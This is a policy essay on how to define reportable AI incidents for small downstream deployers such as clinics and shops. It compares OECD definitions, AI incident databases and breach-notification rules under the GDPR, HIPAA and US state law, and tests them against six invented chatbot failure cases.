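# What Should Count as a Reportable AI Incident for Small Downstream Deployers

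## Small deployers and the purposes of incident reporting

Incident reporting means telling somebody outside an organisation that something went wrong inside it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers have done it for decades, under both legal mandates and voluntary schemes. The practice is newer in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that required reporting for general-purpose AI (models with many different uses, such as those behind chatbots) as of July 2025. California and New York have since passed reporting laws for the companies that build the most powerful models.

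Elsewhere in the United States, a company is mostly subject to older duties, which the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Listed companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and some sectors, including health care and finance, have their own rules. If a company finds alarming behaviour in testing, but there is no breach, no effect on investors and no harmed consumer, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

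The explainer is about companies like OpenAI, but most businesses that use public-facing AI are clinics, shops, recruiters and app makers with a few staff and a software subscription. They had no part in building the system that might fail.

### The supply chain

There are usually several businesses between the people who train a model and the person it harms. A model developer trains the underlying model. A provider builds a product on top of it, such as an intake chatbot for clinics, and supplies that product under its own name. The clinic that puts the chatbot on its website is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. The affected person is anyone whom the system's output harms or puts at risk, whether or not they are a customer. For example, a job applicant whom a screening tool rejects usually has no dealings with the company that made the tool, and may never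 learn that one was used.

The chain can be shorter or longer than this. In 2025, Wei and Heim observed that most model developers also ran the service that users saw, but they expected more intermediaries, each using models from several developers. A clinic could then be two or three contracts away from the model's developer and might not know who it is.

A small downstream deployer is one that has few staff, uses a system other people built, and cannot inspect or change the underlying model. Large deployers often can't inspect the model either, but small ones also have nobody whose job is to watch it.

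Official statistics give a rough idea of how many small deployers there are. The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. In the figures it published in October 2026, 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees said they had, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine and 40.7 percent of those with 250 or more. These are averages over six surveys, which Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. A German survey found higher rates in 2026, with 33 percent of small firms and 73 percent of large ones using AI, according to Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026), which reports figures from the national statistics office. The American question covers any use, from an owner drafting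 emails with a chatbot to a clinic letting one talk to patients, so only some of the 23 percent run a system whose output reaches the public.

### Six invented cases

All six of these are invented.

- Case A: A clinic's intake chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait. The patient later ends up in hospital.
- Case B: A staffing agency uses a CV screener that ranks women lower than men with similar experience. The agency passes the top names on each list to employers.
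- Case C: A shop's support bot invents a refund policy that the shop does not have. Relying on it, 300 customers lose about $40 each.
- Case D: A customer asks an online shop's support bot about an order. The bot's answer shows another customer's address and orders.
- Case E: A trade directory puts an AI-written summary above each listing. One summary falsely says that a named plumber has a conviction for fraud.
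- Case F: A tutoring app's bot encourages a teenager's self-harm. The company that runs the app knows of no injury.

### What a small deployer can see

In each case the deployer is better placed to see the harm than its cause. It hears complaints, and it can read what the bot wrote if the provider keeps transcripts and shares them. It also knows the instructions it typed in, the documents it uploaded and its real refund policy, so the shop in case C can tell immediately that the bot made something up. It seldom knows which version of the model was running on a given day or whether the provider had recently changed it. It almost never sees the same failure at other businesses.

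That last gap is probably the worst. When the chatbot in case A tells one patient with chest pain to wait, the clinic sees a single bad answer and may well dismiss it as a fluke. If the provider serves 200 clinics and holds forty similar transcripts, reading them together would make the fault obvious, but only the provider can see them all.

Complaints tend to go to the deployer. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on consumer products, in which people with a problem went to the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, to the manufacturer 26 percent of the time and to a government agency 10 percent of the time. They expect AI users to do the same and turn to the business they dealt with directly. But the poll covers people who had bought something and knew that it had gone wrong. The women in case B know only that nobody called them back. The plumber in case E may notice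 a drop in work long before finding the sentence that explains it. In case D, the person whose address leaked has the most to lose but saw nothing.

No single party has all the facts, so a deployer's report will nearly always be incomplete, but it can still be useful. Wei and Heim also draw a comparison with aviation. Most reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife reach the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) through one main system, but air traffic staff supply another 7 percent and add detail to a further 7 percent that somebody else had already reported. In case A, the clinic can report what happened to the patient and the provider can report the model version, and neither could get the other's information alone.

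### Who receives a report, and what for

A small deployer might tell the affected person, its supplier, a regulator or the public. They can do quite different things with the news.

Affected people need notice so they can protect themselves. In case D, a customer who learns that a stranger has her address and order history can watch out for scams, and the 300 customers in case C can ask for their money back. In case A, a warning comes too late for the patient in hospital, but not for anyone else the bot told to wait that week. Giving notice requires no understanding of the model, but it has to be quick.

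Providers need incident reports to fix their products. The clinic can switch off its chatbot or add an instruction about chest pain, but every other clinic using the same product still has the fault. A message to the provider takes little effort and reaches the party best placed to fix the product for everyone. Unfortunately, Wei and Heim found that some model developers had no channel for users or the public to report harm, and that existing forms didn't always capture what harm had occurred.

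For a regulator, the purpose of incident reporting is early warning and learning. One clinic's report is weak evidence of a problem, but nine reports about the same product from clinics in different towns are a reason to call the provider. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues for "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, for similar reasons. It argues that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so someone has to collect reports of the harms that occur in use. It adds that existing authorities could deal with many of the problems such a system uncovered, and that the reports would reveal gaps in the law.

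Telling the public about incidents serves accountability, since customers, journalists and legislators can then judge who behaved badly. Volunteers already run AI incident databases that anyone can submit to, but Wei and Heim doubt that databases alone can do more for accountability than raise awareness. Publicity is also riskier for small businesses, because a software company can survive a headline about a bad chatbot answer, while a six-person clinic named in the same headline might not.

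Regulators can use incident reports to punish as well as to learn, and these purposes can conflict. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes, and the prospect of a fine discourages them from doing so. Wei and Heim conclude that systems which pursue both goals are rare because the goals require opposite designs. American aviation addressed this conflict by having NASA, which cannot punish anyone, run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA may not use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

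Copying aviation's NASA-run reporting scheme may not get small AI deployers to report incidents. When the American rail regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Immunity wasn't enough; people also had to believe that a report was worth the trouble of writing. A hairdresser with a booking bot would probably be even harder to persuade than a railroad.

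There is also evidence for the punitive side. Wei and Heim cite work by Kesari on state laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because the laws deterred sloppy practice. The deterrent effect is uncertain, but the finding counts against treating confidential learning as the only model that works.

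A small deployer could report to four recipients with one form. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of anything from pollution to railway accidents at a single point of contact and passes each one to the agency responsible. A business with no compliance officer would need a similar service, because otherwise it would have to start by working out which office to notify.

### The five parts of a reporting duty

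Whoever receives the report, the duty to make it comes apart into the same five pieces:

1. The trigger is the kind of event that brings the duty into play, such as an injury or a leak of personal data.
2. The threshold is how severe, widespread or probable the event must be before the business has to report it.
3. The causal link is how closely the system must connect to the harm. A rule may require that the output caused the harm, or settle for a contribution, or for a reasonable possibility of one.
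4. Knowledge is what the business must know, and how sure it must be, before the duty binds it.
5. The clock is the deadline, together with the moment from which it runs.

Small changes to any of these can decide whether a case is reportable. For example, some American states exempted encrypted data from the trigger for breach notification, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. According to Kesari's study, states that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Vague wording has much the same effect as a loophole. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers who, when the rules were unclear about which defect documents they had to hand over, denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same defects.

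Thresholds are hard to set because harm varies in both severity and the number of people affected. Case A involves one person and may be grave. The losses in case C total $12,000, which is not catastrophic, and no single customer lost enough to complain. A threshold based only on the worst individual loss will miss case C, while one based only on the number of people affected will miss case A.

The right reporting threshold also depends on what the reports are for. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm, so a threshold set at serious injury would exclude nearly everything useful to a system meant for learning from incidents. A threshold set too low would overwhelm the agency with reports. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to state clearly what outcome they want and let that guide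 the threshold. Policymakers can hardly follow this advice if nobody has decided whether the rule exists to warn people or to punish firms.

Small deployers are least equipped to establish causation. The patient in case A already had chest pain and might have gone to hospital whatever the chatbot wrote, though the delay may have made things worse. To prove that the advice caused the harm, the clinic would need the hospital's records and a medical opinion. To explain why the chatbot gave that advice, it would need access to the model's internals, which it doesn't have. If the rule requires proven causation, the clinic will either do an investigation it can't afford or, more likely, decide that it has nothing to report. A receptionist could apply a "may have contributed" test, but that test will also include many events in which the chatbot made no difference.

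In Case B, the agency may not know there is a problem, because no single ranking looks wrong. The pattern appears only when someone compares how men and women fare over hundreds of CVs, and the agency may never have done that. If the reporting duty covers only problems a business actually knows about, the agency has a reason not to look. The duty could instead cover problems the agency ought to have known about, but that amounts to a duty to monitor, which costs money every month even if nothing goes wrong. For a firm of five people, the choice between these two rules probably matters more than anything in the definition of an incident.

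A reporting deadline that runs from the incident itself can expire before a small business learns of the incident. American securities rules avoid this by giving listed companies four business days from when they decide that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors. That is generous, since the company largely controls when the deadline starts to run. Wei and Heim suggest a phased approach for severe AI incidents, in which the business files a short first notice soon after discovery and adds details later. That would suit a deployer that knows what its bot wrote but won't know why for weeks.

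But even "discovery" is hard to define. In case F, the message is logged as soon as the bot writes it. A parent might send a screenshot that evening, an employee might open the log a month later while looking into a billing complaint, or neither might happen.

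## Incident, hazard, near miss and malfunction

AI incident databases and AI laws define "incident" differently. A common starting point is the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that writes policy standards for its members. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out this definition, which followed an OECD review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of four kinds of harm. An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms.

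Each term has a "serious" version, which raises the bar differently for each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | A violation of human rights, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A serious violation or a serious breach |
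| Property, communities, environment | Harm | Serious harm |

A serious AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to anything in the right-hand column, or to a disaster that a community can't cope with on its own.

The health row gains a concrete test, death, and the infrastructure row gains another, irreversibility. A power cut that engineers fix in a day is reversible, so it would not be serious on that ground, however many homes lost power. In the rights and property rows, the OECD only repeats the word "serious". Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious. That makes sense for a document that many governments had to accept, but it gives a shop owner no numerical threshold.

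Their clarifications matter more to small deployers than the four headings do. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, damage to a person's reputation counts under rights, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Misuse of a system counts as use, and several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

Malfunction is only one of three ways an AI system can lead to an incident. A CV screener that copies an employer's past preference for men may be working as its maker intended and still harm the women it ranks lower. A booking bot that prints every reply twice has malfunctioned, but the fault is neither an incident nor a hazard unless it could plausibly harm someone.

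### The six cases under the OECD's terms

| Case | Classification | Kind of harm | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot tells patient with chest pain to wait | Incident if waiting made the patient worse, otherwise a hazard | Health | Medical evidence that the clinic does not have |
| B: screener ranks women lower | Incident | Rights | Whether the ranking breaks discrimination law where the agency works |
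| C: bot invents a refund policy | Incident | Property (financial loss) | Little, though whether $12,000 is "serious" is open |
| D: bot shows another customer's orders | Incident | Rights (privacy) | Whether the disclosure breaks a law that protects privacy |
| E: summary invents a fraud conviction | Incident | Rights (reputation) | Whether any reader saw the summary |
| F: tutoring bot encourages self-harm | Serious hazard on the known facts | Health | Any sign that the teenager suffered, even without physical injury |

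Each of the six cases is either an incident or a hazard. Only Case F is initially classified as a hazard, and although the company knows of no injury, there may have been one. If the messages left the teenager in distress, the case would be an incident, because the OECD counts psychological harm.

Case B is an incident even if the agency never notices the pattern, because the OECD's definition does not require anyone to know about the harm. It also sets no minimum loss, so a customer who loses $2 has suffered harm to property. Neither feature is a flaw in a definition meant for gathering statistics and comparing countries. But a law that used this definition alone as its reporting trigger would require every shop with a chatbot to report constantly, including events it had no way of detecting.

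### Two databases, two other scopes

The AI Incident Database, a public archive maintained by volunteers and researchers, uses a different boundary. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors work from press reports, court filings and other public documents and do not rule on whether each claim is true. An AI system need not be the main cause of the harm to be implicated. An editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

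The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model. The database credits decades of improvements to safety systems and training with an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Learning this way requires collecting close calls as well as crashes, but the editors also wanted actual events. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that built up in the first two years because they concerned risks that nobody had yet seen realised. The editors now file these separately as "issues". In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues planned to bring "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 edition of the guide still uses "issues".

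AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent repository, has a third definition. According to the version quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), an incident is a sudden event that "becomes public", amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and has caused or could cause harm. The harm clause may be a recent addition, since the version quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) ends at "crisis". According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), the repository covers subjects as varied as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, and it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024.

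Requiring that an event have become public suits a project that documents controversies, because its contributors can only record what they can read. It would not work as a trigger for a reporting duty, which is meant to capture events that journalists miss. The clinic in case A would not have to report until a journalist found the patient.

### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD followed its definitions with a standard set of questions for incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its own monitor of AI news and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 that filled gaps, which makes 29. Seven are mandatory:

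1. a title
2. a description
3. how the AI system relates to the incident
4. who is submitting the report
5. supporting material
6. severity
7. type of harm

The clinic in case A could complete all seven, though some would be awkward. It can tick several boxes for the system's role, including "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "failure to act", so it need not prove causation. It must rate severity as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or "other", which requires a judgement the OECD left undefined. Its best supporting material is the chat transcript, which contains a patient's health information.

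The question about who is submitting has boxes for governments, NGOs, developers and providers, users, affected people and others with knowledge of the event, but not for deployers. The clinic would have to call itself a user, like the patient, or tick "other". Since a deployer has facts that neither the provider nor the patient has, a national version of the form should add a box for deployers.

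The clinic could also fill in most of the 22 optional criteria. It knows the country, the industry, the business function, the date of the first known occurrence, roughly how many people were affected and what it did afterwards. It would have to ask its supplier for the version of the system, any link to the training data or the model, and whether several AI systems interacted, or leave those blank. Perset and colleagues made these criteria optional, which is the right choice for small businesses. By design, the framework has no rule on when to report. It is a data format that governments can attach to whatever reporting duty they adopt.

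The OECD does not appear to have revised any of this in 2026. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the 2024 definitions word for word, and Sidhu and colleagues, writing in July 2026, treat them as current. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and synthetic media. The monitor takes its entries from news outlets, and the OECD describes a channel for direct submissions as still in development, so a clinic cannot yet send a completed form to the monitor.

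### One faulty model, 200 shops

Suppose the provider of the bot in case C supplies it to 200 shops, and after an update it invents the same refund policy in all of them. If 300 customers at each shop lose money, this could be counted as one fault, 200 affected businesses or 60,000 people who lost money. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice between such counts among the field's open problems.

The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows repeated failures to be counted as one incident but doesn't require it. The AI Incident Database uses the term "variant" for a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known one and has substantially similar causes and harms. In principle, the database could therefore hold 200 linked records, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to multiply records for their own sake. A separate record needs its own documentation and must be of some use to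 people searching the database, so a shop that no journalist has written about would get no record.

The OECD's monitor uses language models to group news articles into events, and adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so the count depends partly on how long newspapers keep covering the story. According to the OECD, the monitor showed about 13,664 incidents and hazards in late February 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had reached number 1618 by the end of July. The OECD's total comes from software that sorts the news and includes hazards, while editors write each record in the AI Incident Database by hand, so the gap between the totals doesn't show a difference in how dangerous AI is.

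Whether a reporting threshold applies to a small deployer depends on how losses are counted. The fault cost each shop's customers $12,000, or $2.4 million across 200 shops. If a law required reports of losses above $1 million and counted them by deployer, nobody would have to report. Counting by fault would put the event over the threshold, but only the provider could add up the losses.

The AI Incident Database keeps reports separate from incidents, so one incident record can hold many reports. A regulator could do the same, with each shop reporting once for its own customers and the regulator filing all 200 reports under one fault. That works only if every report names the product, and the OECD's form makes the name optional. The name at least should be mandatory, because a small deployer can find it on an invoice even when it doesn't know the version.

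Start and end dates are no easier to determine. In the refund case, the start could be the day of the update, the first invented answer or the first customer to lose money. The end could be when the provider fixes the bot, the shop switches it off or the last customer gets a refund. Sidhu and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the European Commission's draft template, which has fields for start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them.

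Paeth and colleagues give a much harder example from the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because some of the children went into foster care. A single record for the whole scandal would obscure what happened to each family, but separate records for each family would obscure the system that connects them.

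The database's editors date a record by the harmful event if they can, otherwise by the first known harm, and failing that by lawsuits or press reports. The OECD's "date of first known occurrence" is probably the best date to ask the shop for, because an employee can find it by searching the transcripts.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that almost caused harm but did not, because of chance or intervention. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents. Wei and Heim also count them as incidents and place them third in a sequence of four stages. A hazard is a flaw in the system, a situation exposes that flaw to the outside world, and then a near miss or a harm event follows. Borrowing aviation's vocabulary can cause confusion over the term "serious incident". Until the end of 2022, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Occurrence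 category taxonomy and terminology* defined a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicated that an accident had nearly happened. The OECD defines it as one in which grave harm has already occurred.

The argument for including near misses is that they come from the same faults as disasters, but happen more often and hurt nobody. If the patient in case A had ignored the chatbot and gone straight to hospital, the clinic would have learned as much about the fault as it did from the bad outcome. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that incident regimes in other security-critical sectors, such as nuclear power and aviation, already treat precursors to harm as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. They also cite supporters of mandatory reporting for all incidents and near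 misses, and note another argument for a wide scope, which is that some harms look trivial individually but become severe in total.

One objection to counting AI near misses is that they are too numerous and too vague. Radar records two aircraft on converging paths while trained people watch, but a chatbot's false statement may have no reader who knows it is wrong. Paeth and colleagues note that even a small rate of made-up answers can affect thousands of people when a product has millions of users. The number of reports would depend on the rule a country chooses.

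The harder half of the objection is that the test is vague. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* criticises the OECD's test because a provider's own response staff might not know whether an event "could plausibly" lead to a threat, especially with no relevant expert on call. A receptionist is less able to judge than they are. The same difficulty appears in the AI Incident Database, where annotators coded 100 incidents and recorded 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Those incidents had already attracted public reports, so a clinic's private transcripts would presumably be even less clear.

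Atherton and McGregor use a narrower test. An event is a near harm only if the system started a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system stopped it. They give the example of a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because its own safeguard worked. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error.

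Clinic staff could apply that test. If the bot tells a man with chest pain to wait and his daughter drives him to hospital anyway, the clinic has a near miss. If the provider's filter blocks the message before he sees it, the clinic has nothing to report and will probably never know. The narrow test leaves out useful information here, since a filter that suddenly blocks ten times as many messages is an excellent warning, but the provider already has that information. The more serious gap is that the clinic won't hear about a patient who reads the bad advice, ignores it and tells nobody.

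## What counts as a breach in data-protection law

Data-protection law probably contains the only incident-reporting duty that many small businesses have come across. It applies to a bakery with a mailing list and a dentist with patient files, whether or not either uses AI. The duty covers only events that involve personal data, so it is narrower than any definition of an AI incident.

European and American lawmakers define this duty differently. Case D, in which a shop's support bot shows one customer another's address and orders, is a fair test of each version.

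### The GDPR

Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so a name with a delivery address qualifies. The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

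The definition requires both a failure of security and a resulting effect on personal data. An email to the wrong recipient can be a breach, even with no hacker involved. Case D meets both requirements because the shop's systems should have released only the orders of the customer in the chat, but they released someone else's, and a stranger read them.

The reporting duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the shop. The bot's provider would normally be a processor, which handles the data on the shop's behalf. Article 33 of the regulation requires a processor to tell the controller about any breach without undue delay, however small the risk. This matters for a business that can't see much of its own system. If the provider finds the leak in its logs, it must tell the shop, even if it has already fixed the bug.

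The shop must then notify the national data protection authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of the breach. It does not have to notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it notifies after 72 hours, it must explain the delay.

The reporting deadline runs from when the controller becomes aware of the breach, so it cannot expire before anyone notices. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and allow it to investigate briefly first. If a customer sent a screenshot of a stranger's orders, the controller could probably reach that certainty in an afternoon.

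A shop doesn't have to know why its bot caused a breach before reporting it. *Notification of data breaches*, a page from the Greek data-protection authority (HDPA), lists what the notification covers: the nature and scope of the breach, the kinds of people affected, the cause, the consequences and the measures taken. Article 33 lets the controller supply this information in phases if it doesn't have everything at once. The short first notice that Wei and Heim suggest for severe AI incidents is already normal practice for data breaches.

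Deciding whether a risk is unlikely is harder. A stranger who learns that someone bought a garden hose will probably do nothing, but the orders might reveal an illness, or the address might belong to a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband, and the shop has no way of knowing. Article 33 favours reporting when the shop is in doubt, because the shop may stay silent only if a risk is unlikely.

The lawyer's guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that a controller must notify the authority if a breach poses a risk, but Article 34 requires it to notify affected people, such as the customer, only if the risk is high. It must notify them "without undue delay", with no deadline in hours. It can skip this notice if encryption made the data unreadable, or if it has since taken steps that remove the high risk.

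The controller must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report, with the facts, the effects and the action it took in response. This duty doesn't depend on how risky the breach is, and the authority can ask to see the record.

Article 33 has no exemption for small organisations and no minimum number of people affected. A one-person shop that leaks one customer's address has the same duty as a bank that leaks a million. This protects a customer who is the only person affected by a serious breach. It also means that somebody with no legal training has three days to assess the risk to someone else's "rights and freedoms".

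### HIPAA

The US federal law on health data, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds "covered entities", which include most clinics and health insurers, and "business associates", the suppliers that handle patient data for them. The shop in case D is neither, so suppose instead that the clinic in case A has the same fault and its intake chatbot shows one patient another patient's name, birth date and symptoms.

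HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, a summary from the Department of Health and Human Services, starts with a presumption. The clinic must treat any use or disclosure that the privacy rules forbid as a breach, unless it can demonstrate "a low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". Its assessment has to consider at least four factors:

1. The nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patient. In this example the patient's name is in the message.
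2. Who received it. Another patient has no professional duty of confidentiality, whereas a nurse at a different clinic would have one.
3. Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it. The transcript shows that the patient replied to the message.
4. How far the clinic has reduced the risk. It can ask the patient to delete any screenshot, but it can't check.

All four factors weigh against the clinic, so it would have to notify. Two of the three exceptions cover honest mistakes among authorised staff. The third applies when the clinic believes in good faith that the recipient could not have retained the information, for example because the connection dropped before the message loaded. Encryption also removes the duty to notify if it meets the department's standard.

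HIPAA's test for a breach concerns the data. According to Healthcare Compliance Pros' *Determining Breaches Under HIPAA Omnibus*, the US Department of Health and Human Services replaced an earlier test of risk to the individual to avoid "inconsistent interpretations and results". The change is sensible for small clinics, because a receptionist can establish whether a stranger saw a file but not whether the stranger will do harm with it.

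A clinic that finds even the four-factor assessment too much work may skip it and notify. If it decides not to notify, it must keep documents that justify this, because it has the burden of proof. Rules like this make not reporting more work than reporting, which probably suits a business without a lawyer.

The clinic must notify each affected patient without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovering the breach, even if only one patient is affected. The letter describes the breach, the information involved, what the patient can do and what the clinic is doing. According to the American Medical Association's *HIPAA Breach Notification Rule*, the 60 days run from discovery even if the clinic was unsure then whether the breach had compromised any information.

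The number of patients determines who else must hear, and when:

| People affected | Department of Health and Human Services | News media |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | Once a year, within 60 days after the end of the calendar year | No notice |
| 500 or more | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days | Notice only if more than 500 live in one state or jurisdiction |

The clinic logs small breaches during the year. If it discovers on 10 January 2026 that its bot has exposed one patient's details, it must write to that patient by 11 March 2026, but it has until 1 March 2027 to notify the department. A report made more than a year after discovery is no use as an early warning, although it can still contribute to statistics. The clinic also avoids publicity, because the public list on the department's website, described in the Federal Register's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected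 Health Information* (2009), includes only organisations whose breaches involved more than 500 people.

If the leak happens at the chatbot's provider, the provider has up to 60 days to tell the clinic and should identify each affected patient as far as it can. The clinic's own 60 days to notify patients usually start only when the provider tells it, so a patient could wait almost four months to find out.

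HIPAA also requires small clinics to have written breach procedures, train their staff and sanction employees who ignore the rules. The Federal Trade Commission enforces similar breach-notification rules for vendors of personal health records that fall outside HIPAA.

### State laws

State law governs breach notification for most other American businesses. California passed the first statute in 2002, and Alabama was the last state to follow, in 2018. Merken and Scarcella note that the requirements differ by state and that Congress has passed no comprehensive federal equivalent.

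A typical statute applies when someone acquires computerised data without authority and the data include a person's name together with a listed item. The usual items are a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number with the code that gives access to the account. California adds medical information, health insurance details, biometric data and genetic data, and also covers an email address with its password.

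An address and an order history are not on that list. If the shop in case D sells garden hoses to Californians, California's breach law doesn't require it to tell the customer or anyone else about the leak. If it sells medicines, the orders might count as medical information, and the shop could have to give notice. The same leak that triggers a 72-hour reporting deadline in Germany may have no legal consequence under an American breach statute.

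Many states also have a risk-of-harm exception, but they differ on whether a business must give notice when the risk is unclear. In Florida, a business may skip notice if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably determines that the breach probably won't cause identity theft or other financial harm. Utah requires notice only if the investigation shows that misuse has happened or is reasonably likely. An inconclusive investigation, which will be common among small businesses, therefore requires notice in Florida but not in Utah. California has no such exception, so businesses there don't have to assess the likelihood of harm.

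Whether an organization must report a breach to the state attorney general often depends on the number of residents affected. Texas requires a report when a breach affects at least 250 residents, Florida at least 500 and California more than 500, while New York requires one if even a single resident must be notified.

Each of these rules is fairly simple, but the applicable law depends on where the affected people live, not where the business is. A shop in Ohio that ships to thirty states might have to read thirty statutes. This is a strange burden to put on the businesses least able to handle it. Many will presumably follow the strictest law they know about and hope that is enough.

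### Why counts and lists are easy to apply

A shop owner can count customers and check a message against a list of data types without a lawyer, the provider's help or any idea of how the model works. Two shop owners with the same facts should reach the same answer. The GDPR's risk test has none of these advantages, because it depends on what a stranger might do with the information and on the circumstances of the person it concerns.

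A list of covered data types reflects its drafters' guess about which data are dangerous. Legislatures first wrote the American lists to address identity theft, so the lists cover bank account details but very little of the data relevant to stalking. Legislatures also have to amend a list each time a new kind of data starts to matter. A threshold based on the number of people affected can exclude a breach that causes a serious problem for one person.

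HIPAA avoids most of that second drawback. The 500-person threshold affects how soon an organization must notify the department and whether it must also notify the media, but every affected patient gets a letter. Patients get quick notice so they can protect themselves, while the regulator, which can do little about one misdirected message, gets small breaches in a yearly report. This is the best idea in the three models, and a rule for AI incidents could borrow it.

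The three models also differ in how sure a business must be before it reports. The GDPR and HIPAA make reporting the default and require the business to justify not reporting, while Utah's wording requires evidence of misuse before a business has to report. The first approach produces more reports, many of them pointless, and the second gives a business a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

### The proposal to raise the GDPR threshold

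The EU is considering a change that would greatly reduce the number of breach reports. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. This bill is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. Under it, only data breaches likely to result in a high risk would have to be reported to the authority, and the deadline would be extended from 72 to 96 hours.

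The bill has not become law. Member states settled their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position includes the 96-hour deadline but doesn't change anyone's obligations yet (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). Final negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which may take a while. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish business federation reported that the Parliament's talks had paused after a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*). For now, the shop in case D must still report within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely.

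The higher threshold arguably weakens the case for a longer deadline, because an authority that hears only about the worst breaches needs to hear about them sooner. The Council of the EU's June working note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), shows that the Council's presidency kept the deadline at 72 hours in earlier drafts for roughly this reason. The presidency moved to 96 hours after several governments demanded more simplification.

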